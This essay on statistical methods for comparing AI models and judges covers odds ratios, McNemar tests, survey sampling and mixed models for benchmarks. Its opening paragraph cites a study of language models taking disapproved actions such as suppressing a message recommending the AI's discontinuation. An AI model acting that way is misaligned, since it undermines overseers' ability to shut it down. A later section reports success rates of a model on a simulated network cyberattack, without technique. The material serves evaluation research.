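The best argument for odds ratios in AI evaluation comes from Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*. They studied when language models take actions that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features of the situation across 11 test environments and 23 models, and the rate of bad behaviour differed greatly between combinations. A rise from 1% to 5% (an odds ratio of 5.2) and a rise from 50% to 54% (an odds ratio of 1.2) are both four points, but they regard the first as much more important. Changes from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all have an odds ratio of about 2, and they consider it desirable to treat them as equal.

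An odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles a rate only when the rate is low. It raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, but it raises a rate of 33% to only 50%, and a rate of 96% cannot double. The caption of the paper's summary chart could easily mislead readers, because it says that an odds ratio of 2 "loosely" corresponds to doubling the rate of unsanctioned behaviour.

Applying an odds ratio also keeps accuracy between 0% and 100%. Adding 10 points to an accuracy of 95% gives 105%, whereas multiplying its odds by 1.5 gives 96.6%. Logistic regression keeps its predictions within these limits by modelling the log-odds as a sum of effects, as the hierarchical models of Luettgau and colleagues do. Each effect converts directly into an odds ratio, but to get a difference in points, the analyst must also specify a starting rate.

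Decisions, however, usually depend on how many outcomes will change. If a company has 10,000 responses to grade, the 12-point gap between the judges means about 1,200 more correct verdicts. For a judge that is already right 98% of the time, an improvement with the same odds ratio of 2.16 means only about 106 more. A reader who knows only the odds ratio can't tell these situations apart.

A meaningful threshold is also easier to set in points than as an odds ratio. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls two judges different if the 95% interval for the accuracy difference excludes zero, and at parity if the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. Otherwise the comparison is inconclusive. The authors chose the 5-point margin after seeing the data, which weakens their findings of parity, but readers can still judge whether 5 points matter. Under this rule, the comparison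 of judges A and B would be inconclusive rather than at parity, since its 90% paired interval runs from about 1 to 23 points. No single odds ratio could replace the margin, because a 5-point rise in accuracy is an odds ratio of 1.2 from 50% and 2.1 from 90%.

The choice of scale can determine whether an effect seems to exist. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested whether demands on output format, an assigned persona and urgent language do more harm together than separately. They added up the percentage points lost under each one alone and compared the total with the loss under all three. The largest shortfall was for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 12.2 points lower under all three than the sum predicted.

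Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with a plain prompt and each of three constraints halves its odds of success. Each constraint alone reduces the score to 81.8%, so adding up the losses predicts 65.5% for all three. Halving the odds three times gives 52.9%, which is 12.5 points lower. The constraints therefore interact strongly when effects are measured in percentage points but not at all when they are measured in odds, so anyone who claims that effects are "more than additive" has to specify the scale. The choice of scale can't account for all of their results, because some of the constraints they studied were harmless or even helpful alone, and combining such constraints can't lower the odds unless they interact.

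### Woolf's interval

Bowyer and colleagues write that the central limit theorem can provide an interval for a difference but not for an odds ratio, because the odds ratio is a non-linear function of the two accuracies. The delta method provides one anyway. The slope of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the variance of *p̂* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Multiplying that variance by the square of the slope gives

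Var(log-odds) ≈ 1/( *np*(1 − *p*) ) = 1/(*np*) + 1/( *n*(1 − *p*) ).

The estimate of this is simply one over the number of successes plus one over the number of failures. For two independent parties the variances add, so if *a* and *b* are A's successes and failures and *c* and *d* are B's,

SE(log OR) = √( 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d* ).

The analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the log odds ratio, then converts both limits back to odds ratios. *Effect of a preliminary test of homogeneity of stratum-specific odds ratios* (2011) calls this Woolf's method. If the two judges had graded separate sets of responses, the standard error would be √(1/43 + 1/7 + 1/37 + 1/13) = 0.52. The log of 2.16 is 0.77, and 0.77 ± 1.96 × 0.52 converts to an interval from 0.78 to 5.98. The judges' 20 errors contribute four fifths of the variance, even though the other 80 verdicts were right.

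The logarithm is important because applying the delta method directly to the odds ratio would give 2.16 ± 2.20. The lower limit would be negative, which is impossible for an odds ratio.

Bowyer and colleagues are therefore right only that the theorem doesn't apply directly to an odds ratio. They describe the delta method and use it for the F₁ score, but they left Woolf's interval out of their odds-ratio simulations. That interval does better than their general criticism of large-sample methods would suggest. If two judges are each right half the time and each is tested on ten separate items, summing the probabilities of all possible results shows that Woolf's interval contains the true odds ratio of 1 in 96.1% of cases. The normal interval for the difference in accuracy contains the true value of 0 in only 91.2%. If both judges are right 80% of the time, Woolf's coverage is 99.6%, but only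 if one counts the interval as containing the true value in the fifth of cases where a judge has a perfect score and the formula breaks down.

### Fisher's test and the posterior

Fisher's exact test avoids the normal approximation by treating the totals as fixed. Together the judges gave 80 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones. If they were equally good, each wrong verdict would be equally likely to have come from either judge, and the probability that A gave seven or fewer of the 20 would be 10.5%. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives P = 0.21.

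To get an interval, the analyst repeats the calculation for odds ratios other than 1. Given 80 right verdicts in total, the probability that A gave *x* of them is proportional to

C(50, *x*) × C(50, 80 − *x*) × ψ^*x*,

where ψ is the true odds ratio and C(50, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* responses from 50. The lower limit is the ψ at which A would have a 2.5% chance of 43 or more right verdicts, and the upper limit is the ψ at which the chance of 43 or fewer is 2.5%. This gives an interval from 0.71 to 7.05, noticeably wider than Woolf's. *A New Confidence Interval for Odds Ratio* (2019) proposes another exact method, which needs only the two sample sizes and the observed odds ratio. Its limits have no closed formula either, so it also needs a computer.

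For the Bayesian interval, the analyst reuses the random draws made for the difference but divides the odds instead of subtracting the accuracies. The middle 95% of the resulting odds ratios runs from about 0.79 to 5.8.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Fisher-based intervals contained the true odds ratio more often than their confidence level requires, especially in small samples. Many were also useless because they were infinitely wide. This happened to 43.5% of intervals with three questions per model, 17% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 1.9% with 100. The interval has no upper limit whenever the first model makes no errors or the second gets nothing right. The simulations drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, so all *N* + 1 possible scores on *N* questions were equally likely, and the chance of at least one of these two results is 1 − (*N*/(*N* + 1))². This formula reproduces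 their figures almost exactly. Bootstrap intervals for the odds ratio were sometimes practically infinite too.

The Bayesian intervals had excellent coverage at every sample size, but the true accuracies again came from the prior used in the analysis.

Bowyer and colleagues use a result that Altham published in 1969 to explain why Fisher's test is cautious. The test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with an extreme prior, which here adds one imaginary error to the record of judge A, the leader, and one imaginary success to judge B's. With a uniform prior, the probability that B is really the better judge is about 7%. With Altham's prior it is 10.5%, the same as the one-sided P value from Fisher's test.

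### McNemar's test

Judges A and B graded the same responses, so none of these intervals is quite right for them. McNemar's test allows for the pairing by using only the 12 discordant responses. If the judges were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to favour A or B, like 12 tosses of a fair coin. The large-sample version divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

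*z* = (9 − 3)/√12 = 1.73, which gives P = 0.083.

The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 3, in either direction, has a probability of 598/4096, so P = 0.146. The mid-*P* version subtracts the probability of exactly nine for A and three for B, which leaves 378/4096, or 0.092. The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts before dividing.

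*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. An ideal test at the 5% level would find a false difference 5% of the time:

| Version | P value for 9 to 3 | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample | 0.083 | 4.3% | 5.37% |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.149 | 1.9% | 3.57% |
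| Exact | 0.146 | 2.0% | 3.67% |
| Mid-*P* | 0.092 | 3.5% | 4.95% |

The averages look low partly because the scenarios include many success rates close to 0% or 100%, which are less common in practice. Even so, the study advises against ever using the exact and continuity-corrected versions because they miss too many real differences. It recommends mid-*P*, or the large-sample version if the analyst can accept a false-positive rate that is often slightly above 5%, as it was in 29% of the scenarios. In one of its medical examples, 16 patients entered complete remission after an additional treatment and 6 left it, which gives *P* = 0.033 with the large-sample test and *P* = 0.053 with the exact test.

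AI researchers still use the two versions it rejects. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applies the continuity correction to comparisons of language-model judges on 400 pairs of responses. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) uses the exact version to compare AI and human judges of recorded speech, with at most eight clips per comparison. Only two of its 48 comparisons were significant, and in both, one judge caught the problem in all eight clips and the other caught it in none. With so few clips, the exact test can detect little besides differences this extreme. If two judges disagree on five clips and all five favour the same judge, the exact *P* value is 0.0625 and the mid-*P* value is 0.031.

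### Two odds ratios from one table

The discordant items also give their own odds ratio, 9/3 = 3. Its exact interval comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval for A's share of the disagreements. That share is 9 of 12, so the Clopper-Pearson interval is 42.8% to 94.5%, which converts to odds of 0.75 to 17.2. The mid-*P* interval for the odds ratio is about 0.85 to 13.7.

So the same table has an odds ratio of 2.16 and an odds ratio of 3. They have different estimands. The first is the marginal odds ratio, which compares each judge's overall odds of being right. The second is the conditional odds ratio, which compares their odds on the same item. Suppose that on one item B's odds of being right are *o* and A's are ψ*o*, and that the judges err independently once we know how hard the item is. Then

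P(only A is right) = ψ*o* / [ (1 + ψ*o*)(1 + *o*) ]

P(only B is right) = *o* / [ (1 + ψ*o*)(1 + *o*) ].

The first probability is ψ times the second, whether the item is easy or hard. If ψ is the same for every item, the ratio of the discordant counts estimates ψ.

The two odds ratios differ because odds ratios don't average across groups. Imagine a benchmark that is half easy items and half hard ones:

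| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 3 |
| Hard items | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 3 |
| All items | 42.5% | 57.5% | 15 points | 1.83 |

The odds ratio is 3 for both the easy and the hard items but only 1.83 for the whole benchmark, while the accuracy difference is 15 points in all three cases. Combining the groups moves both accuracies towards the middle of the scale, where a 15-point gap corresponds to a smaller odds ratio. If both judges scored the same items, only the stronger one would be right on 22.5% of them and only the weaker one on 7.5%. The ratio of these two discordant percentages is 3, which correctly matches the odds ratio within each group.

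Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. It isn't a bias, and more data won't remove it. *Making apples from oranges* describes a model of a perfectly randomised medical trial in which treatment multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10. Patients' initial odds vary so much that the outcome rate across the whole population rises only from 50% to about 61.5%, a marginal odds ratio of 1.6. The ratio of rates, by contrast, is collapsible, as Pearce (2026) notes in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*. Its overall value, like that of the difference, is a weighted average of the values in the groups.

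Adjusting for item difficulty therefore usually gives a larger odds ratio from the same results. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), for example, reports conditional odds ratios from mixed models, which are not comparable with an odds ratio calculated from two overall scores.

Eight different splits, from 6 to 0 up to 13 to 7, are consistent with the scores of judges A and B. The marginal odds ratio is the same under all eight, but the conditional one is not, as three of them show:

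| Only A right | Only B right | Marginal odds ratio | Conditional odds ratio | Exact interval for conditional | Exact McNemar P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.16 | infinite | 1.18 to infinity | 0.03 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 0.75 to 17.2 | 0.15 |
| 13 | 7 | 2.16 | 1.86 | 0.69 to 5.5 | 0.26 |

If the judges' errors were unrelated across the whole set of responses, the two odds ratios would agree. The conditional one is larger in the first two rows because the judges tend to fail on the same responses, and smaller in the last because they tend to fail on different ones. (The derivation above doesn't cover the last row, since variation in difficulty alone can't produce it.)

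The conditional odds ratio also has a drawback, because it ignores the items on which the judges agree. A split of 9 to 3 gives an odds ratio of 3 and the same interval whether there were 50 responses or 5,000, although the gap in accuracy would be 12 percentage points with 50 responses and 0.12 with 5,000. The ratio can also remain uncertain when there are many disagreements. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists two models that disagreed on 241 items of Winogrande, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, and split them 121 to 120. The odds ratio is 1.01, with a large-sample interval from 0.78 to 1.30. The paper estimates that separating the two models would take about 2.4 million items, but says to read this figure only as "far beyond resolution".

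The usual interpretation also assumes that a model has some probability of success on each item. Jadhav and colleagues report the ratio of discordant counts for pairs of prompts, but four of their five models always gave their most probable answer. In principle, each prompt then either solves a given problem or doesn't, so that problem has no odds to compare. Their ratio still shows how many problems went from solved to unsolved when the prompt changed, for each one that went from unsolved to solved.

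### Ten runs of a cyberattack

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had become the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

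These attempts aren't paired, because nothing links a particular run of one checkpoint to a particular run of the other. The odds are 6/4 and 3/7, so the odds ratio is 3.5. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/6 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/7) = 0.94, and the intervals are extremely wide:

| Method | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Woolf | 0.55 to 22 |
| Fisher-based | 0.41 to 33 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.56 to 19 |

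Fisher's test gives P = 0.37. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −12 to +60 points, so the newer checkpoint may be far better or slightly worse at this task. Under uniform priors, though, the probability that it is better is about 90%. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

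UK AISI says that the newer checkpoint delivered stronger results, which is true of what was observed. It also had evidence from another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the first checkpoint had never completed. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, that comparison alone gives P = 0.21, but because both results favor the newer checkpoint, together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

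All twenty runs of "The Last Ones" used the same network, so the intervals account only for chance variation between runs, not for the choice of task. A thousand runs of each checkpoint could show precisely how much better the newer one is at this simulation, but not how it would do on a different network. UK AISI cautions that no single benchmark result is a precise measure of capability.

### When one side never fails

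Suppose a system gave harmful responses to 5 of 100 prompts, and its replacement gave none to a separate sample of 100 prompts. The odds ratio is (5/95)/(0/100), which is infinite, and Woolf's standard error includes the term 1/0.

The traditional remedy is to add half a count to each of the four cells. The odds ratio becomes (5.5 × 100.5)/(95.5 × 0.5) = 11.6, with an interval from 0.63 to 212. The correction makes the formula work, but the estimate depends heavily on the amount added. Adding a quarter to each cell gives 22, and adding one gives 6.3. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024) tested the half-count correction in simulations of another statistic, the weighted kappa, with samples of 25 and 50. The correction improved the intervals' coverage but did not always fix it.

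A Bayesian prior also adds imaginary counts, though it does so openly. The uniform prior adds one success and one failure to each system's record. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, adds half of each. The results differ enormously at the upper end:

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Half-count correction | 11.6 | 0.63 to 212 |
| Fisher-based | infinite | 0.93 to infinity |
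| Bayesian, uniform priors | 8.6 (median) | 1.2 to 250 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys priors | 24 (median) | 1.7 to 11,000 |

With no failures in the new system, the data can't rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand or one in a million, so they place no upper limit on the odds ratio. Any finite upper limit comes from the prior or the correction. The accuracy difference depends much less on how small the failure rate is, because these two rates are almost the same distance from 5%. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 11.2 points.

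Whether the new system is "significantly" safer depends on the method. Fisher's test gives P = 0.06 and its mid-*P* version 0.03. The Bayesian intervals and Newcombe's exclude equality, but the other two don't. An evaluator who tried several methods could claim either result by reporting the most favourable one. It is more honest to choose the method in advance and describe evidence like this as borderline.

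### Which measure to report

For most comparisons of judges or models, the main result should be the difference in percentage points, reported with its confidence interval and both scores. A buyer or developer is likely to want to know this difference. It also stays finite when one side has a perfect score, and pairing changes its interval but not what it estimates.

An odds ratio is more useful when an evaluator wants to compare effects across tests with very different starting rates, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, or when the results come from a logistic model. The evaluator should then state whether the odds ratio is marginal or conditional and, if conditional, on what. The report should also translate the odds ratio into percentage points for at least one realistic starting rate. For rare failures, most readers learn more from "5 in 1,000 instead of 10 in 1,000" than from an odds ratio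 of 0.5 or a difference of half a percentage point.

Publishing the counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer. They need each party's successes and failures for an unpaired comparison, and all four cells of the 2×2 table for a paired one.

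## Are evaluation items a sample, as survey respondents are?

Most of the intervals so far are based on the assumption that a benchmark's items are a random sample from a larger population, like the voters in a poll. Pollsters can defend this assumption because they choose voters at random, but few benchmark makers choose items that way. The lack of random selection affects both how wide the interval should be and what quantity it estimates.

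### How survey sampling works

A survey statistician starts with a finite population of *N* members and a list of them, called a sampling frame. The statistician then randomly selects *n* members from the list, giving every member a known, nonzero chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, call this a probability sample and want AI evaluators to use it. The members' answers are fixed and only the selection is random, so the statistician doesn't have to assume that the answers are independent or follow a particular distribution.

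The chances of selection don't have to be equal. Suppose a chatbot held 10,000 conversations last month and customers complained about 1,000 of them. The company grades a random 100 of the 1,000 and a random 100 of the other 9,000. The chatbot did well in 50 of the graded conversations with complaints and 90 of those without. The raw average is 140 out of 200, or 70%. But each graded conversation with a complaint represents 10 conversations, and each one without represents 90. The weighted estimate is (50 × 10 + 90 × 90)/10,000, or 86%. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which divides each outcome *yᵢ* by its selection probability π*ᵢ*:

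θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*/π*ᵢ*.

If every member has the same chance of selection, the estimate is the ordinary average and its standard error is

SE = √( (1 − *n*/*N*) × *s*²/*n* ),

where *s*² is the variance of the sampled outcomes. The factor 1 − *n*/*N* is the finite-population correction. It hardly matters to a pollster who interviews 1,000 of 50 million voters, but it halves the variance for someone who has examined half the population.

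Suppose the 50 responses graded by judges A and B were a random sample from 200 that a company holds. The standard error of the 12-point gap would fall from 6.8 to 5.9 points, and the paired interval would be +0.5 to +23.5 instead of −1.3 to +25.3. An interval that barely excludes zero is weak evidence when it rests on only 12 disagreements, but the same data are stronger evidence about those 200 responses than about responses in general. If the company has only these 50 responses and the judges would repeat their verdicts, we already know that A gets six more right than B, so there is nothing left to estimate.

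### What evaluations lack

Nobody has a list of all the mathematics problems or harmful requests that a benchmark is meant to represent. Without a list, there are no selection probabilities or weights, and no population size *N* for the finite population correction.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. (Arawjo cites this review for the 16% that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.) Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random or stratified sampling for at least some of their items, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. The paper gives conflicting figures for convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are at hand. Its recommendations put the share at 27.0%, but its results list 12.3% that relied on convenience sampling exclusively and "another 27.0%" that used it in part, which would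 make 39.3%. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 after correction for chance.

People also tend to choose items for reasons other than how typical they are. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, where the numbers are chosen so that students can handle them without a calculator, so a model's score there wouldn't predict its performance on larger numbers.

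Filtering for difficulty can distort comparisons between models. Suppose a benchmark's developers try each candidate question once on model X and keep only those it gets wrong. If X's success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, X would average 50% on all the candidates but only 33% on a fresh attempt at the kept questions. Another model that also averages 50% on all the candidates, but whose strengths are unrelated to X's, would still score 50% on the kept ones. The 17-point gap would come entirely from the filter, and adding more questions filtered the same way would narrow the confidence interval around the gap without removing it.

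Templates and near-copies reduce the information in a benchmark. GSM-Symbolic takes questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and generates variants with different names and numbers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic and scored a small language model on them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval had about the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

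Treating each template as a cluster helps, but with ten templates, a bootstrap that resampled whole templates still reached only 85% coverage. In a similar test on SWE-bench Verified, where all 40 tasks came from one software repository, the bootstrap intervals never contained the true score, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from only one. Qiu got better results by estimating the similarity within sources from earlier or separate data and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly. For the average score over single answers, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests.

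Training on an item can change what it measures. Suppose a model saw 10 of a benchmark's 100 questions in training and gets them all right, along with 54 of the other 90. It scores 64% on the benchmark but would score about 60% on new questions. Opinion polls have no close equivalent to this problem. Polls also lack answer keys, which can contain errors. If a benchmark's key is wrong for 5 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) tests ways to find such items in GSM8K and in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from the pattern of many models' answers.

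Evaluators can separate within-item from between-item variance because a language model can answer the same question repeatedly with no memory of its earlier attempts. Pollsters lack this advantage, since a voter who hears the same question ten times remembers the earlier answers.

### These items, items like these, and real use

A score can estimate a model's expected accuracy on these particular items, on items like these, or on the tasks that people will give it in real use. The variance formula from Miller's approach covers the first two. With *n* items and *K* answers to each,

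SE(these items) = √( E[σ*ᵢ*²] / (*nK*) )

SE(items like these) = √( ( Var(*x*) + E[σ*ᵢ*²]/*K* ) / *n* ).

The between-item variance Var(*x*) is missing from the first formula because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same items. Take 100 items whose success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, so that Var(*x*) is 1/12 and E[σ*ᵢ*²] is 1/6. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

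| Answers per item | These items | Items like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 |

There is no column for real use because the results contain no information about how real tasks differ from these items.

An analyst who pools the ten answers per item and treats them as 1,000 independent trials gets a standard error of 1.6 points. That is too large for accuracy on these particular items and half what it should be for accuracy on new items of the same kind. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a study of programming tests in which the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. The error is larger there because a model tends to solve a given programming problem either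 nearly always or nearly never. In the extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. One run then gives its exact accuracy on those problems, but its score on 100 new problems could easily be ten points higher or lower.

With at least two answers per item, the analyst can estimate both standard errors from the observed success rates *p̂ᵢ* and their average *p̄*:

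SE(these items) = (1/*n*) √( Σ *p̂ᵢ*(1 − *p̂ᵢ*) / (*K* − 1) )

SE(items like these) = √( Σ (*p̂ᵢ* − *p̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ).

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem and suggests using the remaining budget to add problems rather than repeat runs. This is good advice for anyone who wants to generalise to new problems. If the evaluator wants to know the accuracy on a fixed list and has already run every problem on it, only more runs can improve the estimate.

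The choice of target can also determine whether an evaluator can call one model better than another. Suppose one model leads by 5 points on 100 items with ten answers each, both models have a within-item variance of 1/6, and the between-item variance of their difference is 1/12. The interval for the gap on these items runs from +1.4 to +8.6 points, so the evaluator can call the leader better on this test. The interval for the gap across all items like these runs from −1.7 to +11.7 points, which includes zero, so the leader may or may not be better on such items in general.

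Ye considers the fixed list the right target when comparing two models on the same published benchmark, and the larger population the right target for a scientific question, such as whether a training method limits what models can learn to solve. That seems right, but people rarely choose a model because they want those exact 100 answers, so an evaluator who reports the narrower interval for the fixed list should say that it applies only to the test.

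### Scoring part of a fixed benchmark

The finite-population correction applies when the target is a fixed list and the evaluator has scored a random subset of it. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, writes the standard error for *k* of *N* items as the standard deviation of all *N* scores multiplied by

√( (*N* − *k*) / ( *k*(*N* − 1) ) ).

For a benchmark of 1,000 items on which a model always gives the same answers and gets 70% right, this gives:

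| Items scored | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 900 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0 |

The finite population correction does not apply to claims about items like those in the benchmark. The population of such items is imagined and has no set size, so *n*/*N* is effectively zero even if the evaluator has scored the whole benchmark.

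If the model's answers vary, the correction applies only to the part of the variance that comes from choosing items:

Var = [ (1 − *n*/*N*) Var(*x*) + E[σ*ᵢ*²]/*K* ] / *n*.

Suppose an evaluator scores 100 of 400 items once each, with the same variances as before. The standard error is 4.8 points. Multiplying the whole variance by 1 − 100/400 would give a standard error of 4.3 points, which is too small because scoring more of the list doesn't make the model more consistent on the items already scored.

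Qiu's formula has the same structure. It has separate corrections for the share of templates drawn and the share of each template's variants drawn, and none for the randomness of the answers. It predicted that concentrating 100 problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure on held-out questions was 3.52. The textbook design effect, which has no such corrections, predicted only 2.77.

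*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) makes a similar point about language models that screen abstracts for a literature review. It calls sampling error "meaningless" when researchers have classified every abstract, because they then have the whole population. Intervals matter when researchers check a random subset to decide whether to trust the model with the rest. The paper also advises against binomial intervals because abstracts are unlikely to be independent. That concern does not apply to a simple random subset, because the random draw justifies the interval even if the abstracts are not independent.

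Nothing comparable is available when the evaluator has picked the subset by hand. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Kline and Masten, 2025) starts from the values that are logically possible for the missing data. It applies this idea mainly to experiments, but the idea works for benchmarks too. If a model gets 70 of 100 hand-picked items right and 300 items remain unscored, its accuracy on all 400 lies between 70/400 and 370/400, or 17.5% and 92.5%. If the 100 items had instead been chosen at random, and the model's answers don't vary between runs, the 95% interval would be much narrower, at about 62% to 78%.

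### NIST's two accuracies

In NIST's report AI 800-3 (February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues named the two computable targets. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is accuracy on items like them. They also added the generalized linear mixed model, a method that AI evaluators seldom use.

Like the hierarchical models of Luettgau and colleagues, a mixed model treats some effects as draws from a shared distribution. These are its random effects, and the analyst estimates the others, the fixed effects, one by one. In a simple version for benchmarks, the log-odds that model *m* answers item *i* correctly is

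log( *p_mi* / (1 − *p_mi*) ) = α*_m* + *bᵢ*.

The fixed effect α*_m* is the model's ability, and the random effect *bᵢ* is the item's easiness. Analysts typically assume that easiness follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and they estimate its standard deviation τ from the data. They calculate generalized accuracy by averaging the success probability over the whole distribution, which includes items that aren't in the benchmark. With α = 1 and τ = 2, for example, a model has a 73% chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly, but its generalized accuracy is about 65%. Very hard items lower the average by more than very easy ones can raise it, because no probability exceeds 100%.

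NIST tested the approach on simulated data and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA Diamond. The methods gave similar accuracies but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, a method that uses repeated answers to isolate the within-item variance gave much narrower intervals than the usual formula. For generalized accuracy, averaging repeated answers also narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

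The mixed model's extra precision depends on further assumptions. In the simple version above, item difficulties must follow a normal curve, and an item that is hard for one model must be equally hard, on the log-odds scale, for all the others. If one model is strong in chemistry and another in physics, the second assumption fails unless the analyst adds a term for each combination of model and subject. NIST says mixed models are more efficient "when well specified" and provide some means of checking the assumptions. An evaluator with plenty of items has less to gain from a mixed model and could reasonably stay with the simple average.

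The estimates also describe the items. The chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were particularly difficult for the models, and difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their accuracy varied more across the table questions. To better estimate generalized accuracy on the table task, an evaluator would therefore mainly need to add questions. On the logic task, repeating the existing questions would help more.

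### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists had much the same dispute fifty years ago. In 1973, Herbert Clark described what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy and illustrated it with a thought experiment by Coleman. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells it. One researcher believes that people handle nouns better than verbs, and another believes the opposite, but nouns and verbs are in fact equally easy overall. Each researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. By luck, one draws easy nouns and the other draws easy verbs, so each finds a statistically significant difference in the direction they expected.

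Each researcher's result is true of the words tested, but both researchers are wrong to treat those words as fixed when making a claim about all nouns and verbs. If word difficulty has a standard deviation of 10 points and each researcher uses 20 nouns and 20 verbs, the choice of words alone gives the difference a standard error of 10 × √(2/20), or 3.2 points. Testing more people would not reduce this error.

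Ball and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, looked for the same problem in claims about what GPT-4 can do. They asked the model how often a word appears in a list, and tried four versions of the task with 500 random lists each:

| Version | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mango" and "peach", equally common | 89.0% | 48.2% | 12.6% |
| "Airedale" and "aspidistra" instead | 91.2% | 29.6% | 7.6% |
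| "Mango" makes up about 70% of the list | 70.2% | 30.8% | 17.6% |
| Original words, question reworded | 96.6% | 76.2% | 21.0% |

For 20 words, the usual interval around the first result runs from 44% to 53%. It accounts for the choice of lists but not for which words were used or how the task was worded. Putting the list before the question raised accuracy to 76.2%. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin of error is only a lower bound. If the four versions were a random sample of ways to set the task, the interval for GPT-4's average accuracy with 20 words would run from about 12% to 81%. But the researchers chose the versions to see what would make a difference, so that range is only an illustration. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones may be less sensitive to such changes.

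*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the same warning to researchers who compare prompts using one output from each. The difference they see may come from variation between individual outputs rather than from the prompts.

The original GSM-Symbolic study is a more consequential case. Its authors, Mirzadeh and colleagues, made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions and tested 25 models. Accuracy was consistently lower on the variants, and they argued that the models lack genuine logical reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all with openly available weights, and fitted a mixed model to each:

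log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × *variant* + *b*(template).

Here *variant* is 1 for a new variant and 0 for an original question, and *b* is a random effect for the template. They resampled whole templates to estimate the uncertainty in β₁. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, even before any correction for testing 20 models.

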